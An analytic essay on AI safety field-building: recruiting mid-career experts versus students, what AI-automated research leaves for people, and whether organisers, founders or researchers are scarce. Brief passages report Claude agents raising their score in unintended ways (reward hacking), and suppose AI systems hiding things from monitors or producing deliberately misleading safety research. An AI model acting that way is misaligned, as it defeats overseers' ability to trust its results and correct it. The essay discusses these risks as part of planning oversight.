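Policy specialists probably have the largest advantage over students. Employers told MATS that candidates for governance jobs most often lacked direct experience of government. Students can read about how a law passes, but it takes years to learn whom to call and when to accept a compromise. A student who starts now can't build ten years of contacts by 2030.

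Recruiting mid-career experts has limits. Many policy jobs require a particular citizenship or a move to Washington or Brussels. An official may also do more good by learning about AI and staying in her post, in which case a career-change programme would not suit her. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites one grantmaker who said that advocacy experience is worth less than it seems, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. The grantmaker thought foundations usually do better to hire a young person who shares their aims and let them learn, though that grantmaker had also started young.

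### How career changes have gone

Much of the recent evidence comes from one interview project, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, whose organisers are trying to move into AI safety at their own expense. They approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written response. Several participants said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks for most non-research jobs. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and then greatly improved how well the organisation worked.

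A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation was sceptical. He thought an employer who hires someone with little understanding of the field's strategy must either limit that person's chances of promotion or risk them later making important decisions badly. He added that people can easily memorise a few points about each school of thought and wrongly believe they understand it. This is a more serious problem for a future director than for an accountant.

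The 18 professionals in the project's later interviews averaged 15 years of experience, and 13 of them called this the most complicated career change they had ever made. Seven had come to feel unable to keep investing in it. Five had given up on the usual routes and started something of their own. Only three are known to have won a career grant or a paid fellowship.

Learning about AI seems to have been the smaller part of the difficulty. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events someone had attended. One candidate with about 15 years in digital products found that organisations couldn't think how to use those skills. A reader with over 20 years in public health added that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI safety,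 although employers say they want government experience.

Employers may have good reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive operations records did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

The interviews probably make changing careers look harder than it usually is. Most of the professionals heard about the project through its first article, which was about how hard it is to get into the field, and people who had switched easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying, and they interviewed no students for comparison, though many students fail to get in too. The study is good evidence that motivated, experienced people can get stuck, but it can't show how often.

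### Approaching experts directly

A 2026 essay, *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, argues that the field should actively recruit mid-career professionals, whom it can judge by their past work, instead of waiting for them to apply. It argues that fellowships don't suit these professionals because they require established people to give up too much for too little security. It proposes instead a short workshop, followed by a grant and then help matching each person with advisers, a co-founder or an employer.

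The model for the first step is Praxis, an event for champion debaters. Its organisers searched a decade of competition results for the best debaters and invited them directly. The guests did some reading, then attended two days of talks and discussions. The organisers are now helping interested guests apply for jobs and programmes. The essay proposes similar events for mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals, and estimates that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach them enough about AI safety. It doesn't report how many debaters have changed careers.

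A commenter doubted that so little preparation was enough, except perhaps for some operations jobs. He also didn't want to remove every obstacle, because obstacles select for commitment, though he accepted that they also exclude some committed people with families. He was wary of recruiting too many debaters, who might argue very persuasively for the wrong strategy. The essay recommends leaving the field's internal disagreements out of the workshop, since motivated people will study them later, but the commenter thought most people need help to understand a view they don't share.

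The interviews suggest a different weakness. The 18 professionals were already motivated and still struggled to find work, so a workshop that inspires another hundred people could simply leave more people looking for jobs. The last step, finding each person a job or a co-founder, therefore matters most, but the essay has the least evidence about it. It would be safer to start with a few jobs that organisations can't fill and look for experts who could do them than to inspire a group of experts first and then look for jobs.

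### Whom programmes recruit now

Programmes have become more open to experienced people, but they have not generally moved away from students. Anthropic said its first fellowship, which began in March 2025, was "focused on helping mid-career technical professionals transition" into safety research. Its call for 2026 broadened the stated focus to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience".

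The typical MATS fellow falls between a student and a mid-career expert. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median age was 27, about 20% had no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% had a PhD. The oldest fellow in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. For autumn 2026, MATS encouraged applications from policy professionals, particularly those with backgrounds in fields such as national security, cybersecurity and nuclear policy.

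The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then fell to 8% in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The drop may not be real, because the percentages for that cohort add up to only 75%, which suggests that many applicants' education is missing from the data.

BlueDot Impact doesn't seem to publish its students' ages or experience. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* explains that the organization originally made its courses part-time because it expected the most able people to have demanding jobs already. It offers career-change grants and now also runs its courses in an intensive one-week format.

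The largest funder has made a similar change. In 2020 it launched a programme called early-career funding, mainly to pay for graduate study. *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition funding program* later announced a new name for the programme and explicitly included people further on in their careers, though the funder still expected graduate study to account for a large share of the grants. The funder, which has since changed its own name, has also closed a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers. The closure alone is weak evidence of a change in priorities, since programmes close for many reasons.

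### Do experienced recruits become useful sooner?

Mid-career experts probably do better than students in research, but the published evidence is thin. Kidd says that fellows with earlier research experience do much better at MATS on average. Anthropic reports that over 80% of the fellows in its first cohort, which was meant for mid-career people, produced papers and over 40% later joined the company full-time. Those results are excellent, but they aren't broken down by experience, and such a selective programme might have done as well with talented students.

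The success stories vary a lot. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company. He received a grant for three to six months, took an internship testing whether AI could design proteins, and was offered a permanent job. He estimates that he would have started several months later without the grant. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, took a master's degree in machine learning, co-authored a research paper during it, and did an internship before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. Both were fairly early in their careers, and the funder chose them as examples, so they are weak evidence of how a typical 45-year-old would fare.

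MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested whether information from applications, including education, predicted how highly mentors later rated fellows. This information accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. But the analysis covered fewer than 70 fellows per cohort, all of whom MATS had already selected, and it left out years of work experience.

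MATS could run a better test, mostly with records it already has. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* links applications to later papers. If MATS added each fellow's work history, it could compare how long students and experienced people take to publish. It should compare people within the same cohort, because older cohorts have had longer to publish. In one older cohort, 31 of 33 fellows have published since the programme, compared with 12 of 87 in a recent one. At Kidd's percentages, a cohort of 120 has about 24 undergraduates and 18 people with PhDs, so MATS would need to combine results from several cohorts.

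Even that would leave out experts who never got in or couldn't leave their jobs to take part. A fairer comparison would follow people from their first application to an introductory course and record when each began useful paid work, what it cost to get them there, and whether they were still in the field three years later. Papers would be a poor measure for managers and policy specialists. One could instead count the researchers an organisation was able to add after hiring a manager, and ask officials whether they had used a policy specialist's advice.

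## Is it worth training people when AI does much of the research?

A student who takes an introductory course in January 2027 may not become a useful researcher until 2028 or later. By then, AI may run most of the experiments she is learning to run. Whether she is worth training depends on what the field will still need people to do, and the best clues come from the work AI already does at AI companies.

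### How much research AI does now

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude was estimated to have led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task means roughly that Claude does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

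To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The 26% is therefore one AI's judgement of another's role, and it doesn't measure how important the tasks were.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that the most important work still needs people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the company's current acceleration. But METR found that without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

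AI is much better at running experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code for training a small model. In April 2026, Anthropic's best model made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude judge rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the figure was only about 20%.

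AI does fairly well at research jobs outside the big companies too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A project plan with a third of its requirements missing may be of little use, so this score doesn't mean the models could replace 65% of the staff.

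### What AI has done in safety research

The clearest example in safety research is an experiment on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Anthropic measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half the gap.

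Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and closed 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then closed 97% of it in five more days by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing what they found. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

People had still chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells, and the agents sometimes raised their score in ways the researchers had neither anticipated nor wanted. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems where a computer can score the outcome, and that designing good tests is becoming the main difficulty, rather than having and testing ideas.

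Many safety questions have no such score. Nobody can easily grade a theory of how an AI system would behave if it had far more power than any existing system, or a proposal for international control of AI. There seems to be no public estimate of how much of the field's safety research AI does. Anthropic's 26% covers all its AI development, so it shouldn't be applied to safety alone.

### Will newcomers ever catch up with AI?

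In a 2026 online discussion of field-building, one participant guessed that perhaps half of those who start serious work or study in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability, because AI will improve faster than they do. The participant expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment, such as introductory courses.

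One reply was that newcomers can use the same AI systems. A student who can't program well can ask an AI agent to write the code, so she may not need five years of research experience to contribute. But someone answered that AI could soon manage groups of AI agents too, unless the human manager knows something about AI safety that the agents don't.

AI tools also help some people more than others. In the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a short 2025 essay, one researcher said they found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because they could then recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. A beginner who can't tell the difference may produce bad research faster. Models have improved a lot since then, but the same problem will arise wherever their mistakes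 are hard to spot.

The other main reply was that little of the field's impact comes from research. The sceptics accepted that their argument applies much less to policy and communications.

Even if the guess of one half is right, recruiting may still be worthwhile. If half of the recruits from the earlier example's course contributed nothing, the researcher who ran it would still gain three researcher-years for the one she gave up. At Wage's rate, a year of recruiting yields 2.5 researcher-years if recruits stay for five years. Halving that leaves 1.25, which is much closer to the one year spent. The case for recruiting weakens further if the successful half also become obsolete after a year or two.

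### Substitutes and complements

People who fall behind AI may still be useful. An architect may be worse at laying bricks than every builder on the site, but a good plan becomes more useful as the number of builders grows. Economists call two kinds of labour complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can take the other's place.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* applies this distinction to AI safety. If people and AI are substitutes, people do some of the research and AI does the rest, so a person's work today may be a tiny part of the total. If they are complements, people direct and judge the work of many AI researchers, so their knowledge makes all of that work more useful.

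The two small models below are only meant to illustrate how much this matters, and their units are arbitrary. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and AI labour rises from 1,000 units to 100,000.

complements: output = √(people × AI labour)

substitutes: output = people + AI labour

| | AI labour | Total output | Added by one more person | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
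| Complements | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Substitutes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Substitutes | 100,000 | 101,000 | 1 | 1 in 101,000 |

If people and AI are complements, an extra person adds ten times as much output after AI labour grows as before. If they are substitutes, an extra person adds the same amount as before, but that amount is a much smaller share of the total.

The last column is probably the better measure of her value, because it shows how much sooner the field gets its results. A year of her work brings them forward by a little over four hours if she adds one part in 2,000, and by about five minutes if she adds one part in 101,000. By this measure, the growth in AI labour leaves her value unchanged if people and AI are complements, and cuts it to about a fiftieth if they are substitutes.

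Both models leave out limits on computing power, which are one reason Cotra thought researchers had to become about ten times faster to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a lower guess of about five times. According to IT之家, Anthropic says safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so these limits may matter less for safety.

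### Which tasks still need people?

The substitutes model best fits running well-defined experiments. Once someone has chosen the question and the measure of success, Claude can already match or beat skilled people at the rest of the work. If a lab can buy more AI labour at $22 an hour, another person who mainly runs such experiments adds little.

Choosing problems is closer to the complements model. When Claude agents can finish a project in days, a researcher's choice of problem directs far more work than it used to, so choosing well matters far more. Designing a test is similar, because the agents will pursue whatever the test rewards, including things nobody wanted.

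Checking results is harder to classify. In computing, Amdahl's law holds that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic ran into this when Claude began writing most of its code and human review became a bottleneck. If every result needed a person's approval and each person could check 50 a year, another reviewer would add 50 approved results a year, no matter how many more results AI produced.

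But companies have a strong reason to automate any task that delays the rest of their work. Anthropic now has Claude review each proposed code change, and calculates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Its monitoring of AI agents is also mostly automatic. In August 2026 it analysed over a billion agent decisions, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 actions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to people.

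Someone still has to decide how far to trust the automatic reviewers. If Claude checks Claude's work, both may miss the same mistake, or a system with bad aims might hide things from its monitor. People can test for these problems by planting known errors or comparing several models, though AI will do much of that work too. People will probably keep the final decision to rely on a system for longer, if only because governments and companies will want somebody to be responsible for it.

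Nobody knows how long people will remain better at choosing problems. Anthropic thinks AI may eventually acquire research judgement, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. AI may therefore complement human researchers for a few years and then substitute for them. A recruit who is ready in one year could be very useful in that period, but one who needs six years could miss it.

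### The recruiter's own research

Automation can also reduce what the field loses when a researcher recruits instead of doing research. Suppose she plans to spend next year on experiments that AI could do cheaply the year after. If she recruits instead, the field may get the same results a year late. At the Center for AI Safety's research discount rate of 20%, the field loses only about 0.2 researcher-years from the delay, provided somebody has AI run the experiments.

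Her recruits are more exposed to AI progress because they do their work later. Suppose they do all six researcher-years after AI labour has grown a hundredfold. If people and AI are complements, the recruits' share of total output is as large as it would have been before, so recruiting is still worth six times as much as doing the research herself. If people and AI are substitutes, the six years are worth only about 0.12 of a researcher-year today. That is far less than the full year she would give up if AI won't soon be able to do her research, but not much less than the 0.2 she would give up if it will.

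A researcher whose work AI could soon take over loses little by recruiting, but she should recruit people for different work from her own. Someone whose research is hard to automate, or must be done before other research, has more reason to continue it. One participant in the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* ranked methods for supervising AI first, because without them nobody can safely use AI for the rest of the research. They also favoured policy, very conceptual questions, and spending a few years turning problems that AI can't help with into ones it can.

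Doing research also prepares her to direct AI researchers later. If a year of it made her 10% better at directing them for the next five years, that would add half a researcher-year to the one she produces directly. The total of 1.5 would be more than the 1.25 that recruiting yields at Wage's rate if half of recruits never contribute, but only half of the three researcher-years from the course.

The critic in that discussion thought this kind of experience would matter less than the essay suggests, because the need for expert supervisors would pass quickly, while the lack of safe ways to use powerful AI would hold research up for longer. The essay's defender replied that nobody can measure how safe a given use of AI is without the scientific understanding that comes from direct research. If that is right, supervision methods and basic research can't replace each other, and the field needs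 some people working on both.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

The switching rule assumed that a recruit's research is worth nothing if human research stops mattering before she finishes it. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, another 2025 essay, disputes this, arguing that AI could take over unfinished research and would do so more reliably if people had already worked out what the problem is and what a solution might look like. Without that groundwork, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

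The argument applies best to slow, theoretical subjects such as decision theory, which may not produce anything practical for decades if people work on them without AI. A commenter drew a parallel with research on ageing, where scientists have to follow the same people for many years. AI can analyse the data quickly, but only if someone began collecting it long ago.

One critic accepted that half a theory is better than none but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful than work people have time to finish. Researchers could have spent the same time making present systems safer. If the theory is wrong, handing it over might also send many AI researchers in the wrong direction. The critic suspected that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

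Another objection is that someone has to choose what research the AIs do. One participant expected the leaders of AI companies to choose, so a research agenda they don't respect would not be pursued. The economist would answer that the labour can be bought elsewhere. Another participant made a similar point, that outsiders can already direct publicly available models nearly as good as the companies' own. Others doubted that this would last, because companies own most of the computing power and may keep their best models for themselves or trusted customers. If AI improves fast enough, a model released 90 days late could be far behind the companies' newest.

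An AI system that people don't yet know how to make safe might also do poor or deliberately misleading safety research. A written research agenda helps with this problem only if it tells people how to check the answers, and writing those instructions takes someone who knows the subject well. The problem is therefore a better reason to have experienced researchers write down their unfinished ideas than to recruit beginners. A newcomer could still help by turning a vague question into one with a clear test.

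### How do beginners learn if AI does the beginners' work?

Anthropic describes a typical career in three stages. New staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior staff decide which goals are worth pursuing. Claude has become good at these kinds of work in the same order. That leaves people with the senior work, but researchers have usually learned it through years of junior work.

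Published evidence on how this affects junior researchers in AI safety seems to be mostly anecdotal. One Anthropic employee said that Claude had done a piece of work in one or two days with very little help, and that the same results from a junior colleague would have left them "mildly impressed". Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help with a script. Claude is faster, but each favour it replaces was a chance for people to work together and, for a beginner, to learn from someone and perhaps earn a reference.

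Employers may become less willing to hire juniors, since many already say they have too few people to supervise them. But a beginner with AI agents can try many more ideas in three months than a fellow could in 2022, and she will see more of those ideas fail. That may teach her judgement faster than writing code did.

A fellowship could find out by randomly assigning some fellows to rely heavily on AI agents and others to do more of the work by hand. At the end, experienced researchers could give everyone the same set of papers, some with serious hidden flaws, and ask which results they would trust and what to study next. Fellows should take this test both with and without AI tools. If those who relied on agents did as well or better, programmes could cut a lot of technical training and shorten the training lag.

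### Recruiting for work that will last

Much of the work in policy, communications and management is also easy to automate. AI can draft a briefing or design a chart, and Epoch's tests included both graphic design and planning. So although AI safety is short of people in these fields too, moving recruits there from research may not keep them useful for longer.

A job seems more likely to last if it depends on authority or personal trust. Anthropic points out that more intelligence doesn't let anyone hold an election before the constitution allows it, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. A minister's adviser may use AI for all her analysis and still matter because the minister listens to her. An auditor with a legal right to inspect a company, or a manager who can stop a model's release, would still matter because of those powers. These positions take time to reach, so recruiters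 should look first to people who already hold them or are close to it.

It makes sense to favour technical recruits who can start within a year and to teach them to choose problems, design tests and find mistakes in AI-written research. They still need some practice in running experiments, since people find it hard to judge work they have never tried. Programmes that take several years are harder to defend unless AI progress slows. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but hasn't ruled it out. If one came, the field would need many more researchers. A programme can prepare for that fairly cheaply by keeping its curriculum, mentors and list of good applicants ready, even if it trains fewer beginners for now.

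## Which kind of work is short of people now, and who should do it?

If research groups are turning away good applicants while fellowships can't find anyone to run them, one more organiser may add more than one more researcher, even if research matters more overall. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that field-builders and some kinds of researcher are both scarce. Most of the people who report a shortage of field-builders run or fund field-building.

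### How scarce are field-builders?

80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and around 300 fellows for other work. The field may need several researchers for each organiser, so whether 300 is too few depends on how many non-research jobs are unfilled.

The policy think tank IAPS, for example, had thousands of applicants for its fellowship but few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fellowship figure includes unqualified applicants. Still, IAPS struggled to find the one good organiser it needed, and 80,000 Hours has heard similar stories from many other organisations.

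*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes the shortage of field-builders to the experience the work requires. Even a junior field-builder needs to know the field's organisations, people and strategy, and almost no groups of candidates outside AI safety have that experience. A commenter found this astounding, since the environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades. An organiser from the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, would know how to keep volunteers but not which fellowship to recommend to a physicist. If she could learn that in a few months, the shortage is partly due to employers looking for candidates in too few places.

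Direct work has shortages too. According to the same review, the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise others, and people who understand both AI and policy. AI companies sought information security skills in nearly half of their jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board, but very few AI safety programmes teach these skills. Someone with ten years in computer security may therefore be harder to replace in direct work than in running a course.

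### Do programmes train too many researchers?

Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to do research. Clay thinks this selects the wrong people for jobs outside research. Someone at the 94th percentile in research ability would probably not get into a research fellowship, but might be at the 99th percentile in advocacy or government work. Those who do get in often end up in those jobs later, although they are best at research.

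Clay also argued that employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, which puts an experienced manager from outside the field at a disadvantage. A commenter who had done a lot of hiring disagreed. He would usually prefer the former research fellow for a senior management job, because he could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. Clay called this persuasive. The commenter's argument is a good reason to want technical managers, but it doesn't apply to jobs like organising events or talking to journalists.

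None of the three non-research fellowships accepted more than 2% of applicants. Many people seem to want this work, so the shortage may be of training places, or of applicants good enough to fill them. If places are short, a new fellowship for organisers would help more than persuading researchers to change jobs. The count of three depends on how fellowships are classified. The later review found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance, some of which Clay presumably classed as research.

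### Should staff at research organisations switch?

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal thinks people could often do more good by founding field-building organisations, or joining them early, than as marginal hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, METR, GovAI, Epoch, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. Hazell, then her colleague at Coefficient Giving, said he would move "a decent number of people" from research and policy into field-building if he could.

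Her claim holds only if these people are good at starting organisations as well as at research, and Shlegeris of Redwood said he didn't know how many were. The claim is more plausible for a new hire whose employer had a strong second choice than for someone the employer spent a year trying to find.

Bergal's team had 11 staff in early 2026, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. It sees many organisations that are short of staff, so its view is well informed. But it also needs capable people to fund, and it is unlikely to think its own area overrated.

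The other advocates aren't independent of Coefficient Giving, which funds 80,000 Hours, MATS, BlueDot Impact and Constellation. Bergal also commented on a draft of 80,000 Hours' guide, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on material published by MATS and Coefficient Giving. Agreement among these organisations should count as perhaps two or three opinions rather than half a dozen. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are more persuasive because they run a research group, Redwood, that would lose staff if people took the advice, though Redwood also recruits through MATS.

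Salaries are a rough check on how strongly funders believe that field-building needs people more than research does. If one more field-builder did several times as much good as one more researcher, funders could raise field-building salaries until the vacancies filled. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that the median technical job still pays more. Either low pay isn't what keeps people out of field-building, or the people who set salaries are less convinced of its value than the essayists who argue for it.

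### Will money from Anthropic make people scarcer?

A commenter on Bergal's post expected donations from Anthropic's staff to make money plentiful soon. A shortage of good people and projects would then be the main limit on what the field can do, and field-building should start early because it takes time to produce them.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that all of Anthropic's co-founders had committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, and that its employees had pledged billions of dollars in shares, which the company was matching. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the seven founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. Anthropic completed its IPO on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's value reached $1.5 trillion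 and that the founders' pledges are now worth $112 billion.

Most of this money hasn't reached anyone yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody can force them to give. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He still expects the founders to follow through eventually.

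Much of the founders' $112 billion may go to other causes, such as global health. If a tenth of it went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI safety in 2026. Some organisations couldn't accept the founders' money. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, because it evaluates their models. Campaigners for a pause in AI development probably won't be offered much.

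People who remember FTX have reason to be cautious. After the Future Fund opened, some people left their jobs to start organisations, then had to compete for much less money. Jeff Kaufman, who now works on detecting biological threats, pointed out to Transformer that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, whereas FTX's creditors could claw back grants. But the share price could fall sharply before the spring, so it would be unwise to quit a job in expectation of these gifts.

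If the money does come, recruiting becomes more valuable in one respect. A new researcher would no longer compete with an existing one for the same grant, so the field would gain all of her work, not just the difference in value between her project and the one it would have displaced. But she would still need a supervisor, and more money doesn't produce experienced supervisors quickly. Money can also pay for research by AI agents, which Anthropic's agents did for $22 an hour. So the strongest case is for recruiting people who can decide what to fund.

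Grantmaking is one kind of work that is short of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites Hazell's estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. He says Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in size over about a year, while its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million with roughly the same impact per dollar. The team had three grant investigators by late 2025. If it had grown from one, each of the two new hires would have added about $50 million in grants a year. Coefficient Giving would probably have spent the money eventually, so the field benefited by getting it sooner.

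### Does the field need more founders?

In his essay on founders, Ryan Kidd of MATS says he wants AI safety to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take growth of 33 to 78% a year. At its recent rate of about 25%, the field would grow only sixfold in that time. Kidd argues that adding staff to existing organisations one at a time can't close the gap, so the main constraint is a shortage of people who start organisations and training programmes. He thinks they are rare because people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious, while founders have to take risks.

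Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that founding a good AI safety organisation is very hard, and that he generally recommends it only to people with experience in the field. A founder must constantly judge what is best, without a mentor and often without learning whether those judgments were right. Nanda struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked whether Apollo Research had such a co-founder. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had been doing safety research for only about a year, though he had studied machine learning for much longer. Nanda was happy for less experienced people to join a founder who knows the field.

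Habryka agreed that many more people should start organisations, but disagreed with Kidd's reason. He wrote that anyone who only wanted a bigger field could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind and help it hire, since large organisations can absorb many people, but he thinks the results would often be bad. He thinks a founder's value depends on understanding the problem well enough to build something useful, and that size alone is a poor measure of that value.

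Other critics worried that AI safety nonprofits get too little feedback on whether their work is useful. A company that makes a bad product loses customers, but an ineffective AI safety nonprofit may survive for years if it pleases its funders, the AI companies and its peers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone with little experience could build an organisation that all of them admire but that does nothing to reduce the risk. Investors don't solve this problem, because few ideas that reduce catastrophic risk also make money.

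The best reply in favour of founders is that they are harder to replace. An ordinary recruit adds the difference between her work and the runner-up's, but without a founder, the whole organisation might not exist. This argument is most convincing when nobody else is working on the problem. It is weaker for a fifth group testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which may mostly hire people from the other four.

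The evidence for a shortage of organisers is much better than the evidence for a shortage of founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and guesses that people start at most a few tens of AI safety organisations a year. No incubator seems to have published how many promising founders it turns away or how many places it fails to fill.

### Who should do the scarce work?

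The best organiser should do research instead if her lead over the person who would replace her is larger in research than in organising. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Suppose Ana is an experienced researcher and Ben a recent graduate. There are enough mentors for one new training programme, and either Ana or Ben could run it for a year while the other does research. The table shows what each would produce, in researcher-years of average quality.

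| | Doing research | Running the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 4 |

Ana is better than Ben at both running the programme and doing research. If she runs the programme and he does research, they produce 5.5 researcher-years. If they swap, they produce 7, because Ana's advantage over Ben is 2.5 researcher-years in research but only one in running the programme. She should therefore stay in research.

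The answer changes if there is no Ben and nobody else can run the programme. Ana then has to choose between 3 researcher-years and 5, and she should run it. So it matters a lot whether IAPS's trouble is typical. A researcher considering a field-building job should ask the employer who would get it if she turned it down, and what would happen if nobody took it.

Ana should also run the programme if AI can soon do most of her research. If her research were worth only 1 researcher-year, the pair would produce 5.5 researcher-years with her running the programme and 5 with Ben running it. If there were enough mentors for two equally good programmes, Ana and Ben should each run one instead of doing research, which would yield 9.

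In practice, people don't know these numbers, but they can look for signs. Bergal thinks field-building suits people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before joining 80,000 Hours, advises, "If you think you’d be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." That fits the example well, provided it isn't taken as advice to exceptional researchers.

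### Can a field-builder go back to research?

80,000 Hours thinks field-building provides less career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone get later jobs) than direct work, especially outside AI safety, where few employers know what running a fellowship involves. Field-builders also tend to learn a little about many topics and produce fewer papers or reports. If a researcher leaves research for three years, the methods may have changed and her last paper may be out of date when she returns.

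On the other hand, field-builders meet many people, and those in fast-growing organisations can be running something large within a year or two. 80,000 Hours expects their social and entrepreneurial skills to be harder to automate than most. The difficulty of going back to research also matters less if AI will soon do that research.

Someone who is unsure which work suits her is usually safer trying research first, since moving from research to field-building is easier than the reverse. A commenter on Bergal's post thinks people exaggerate the risk of starting with field-building, at least for able people who already work in the field. The commenter suggested that funders insure them by paying $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, to anyone whose attempt at field-building failed and who couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $120,000 to $300,000 per person, but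 the commenter expected most people to find work within months.

Students have less career capital to fall back on. One former organiser regrets much of the time spent starting a university AI safety club because it left less time for learning to do direct work, which the organiser believes has since had much more impact. The organiser advised others to put their own careers first if they expect powerful AI soon and could contribute directly before their recruits could.

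This is one person's judgement, and it may be lopsided because the organiser knows what their own work achieved but may not know what the club's members went on to do. Carey, who also recruited as a student, thinks his recruiting did more good than his direct work at the time. Still, the advice seems right for a student who is a few months from being a useful researcher and whose club would attract mostly beginners.

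### Doing some of both

Many people can do both. A researcher can lead a discussion group for BlueDot Impact, mentor a project for SPAR, or invite local students to a talk and a meal. These small commitments also let her find out whether she is good at field-building without giving up her research job. Someone who wants a longer trial can look for a programme such as the Generator Residency, which gives people three months to launch a project.

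A researcher can do well part-time at the kinds of field-building that benefit most from her knowledge. A few hours of her advice may change a newcomer's project, whereas her help with visas or room bookings is worth no more than anyone else's. Managing other researchers is another way to combine research with field-building, and employers badly want people who can do it.

Some of the hardest jobs to fill can't be done part-time. Constellation was looking for a chief executive in early 2026, and several organisations want a head of operations so that they can grow. An experienced manager who does little research has the strongest reason to take such a job. A researcher who would be equally good at it should first find out whether such a manager has applied.
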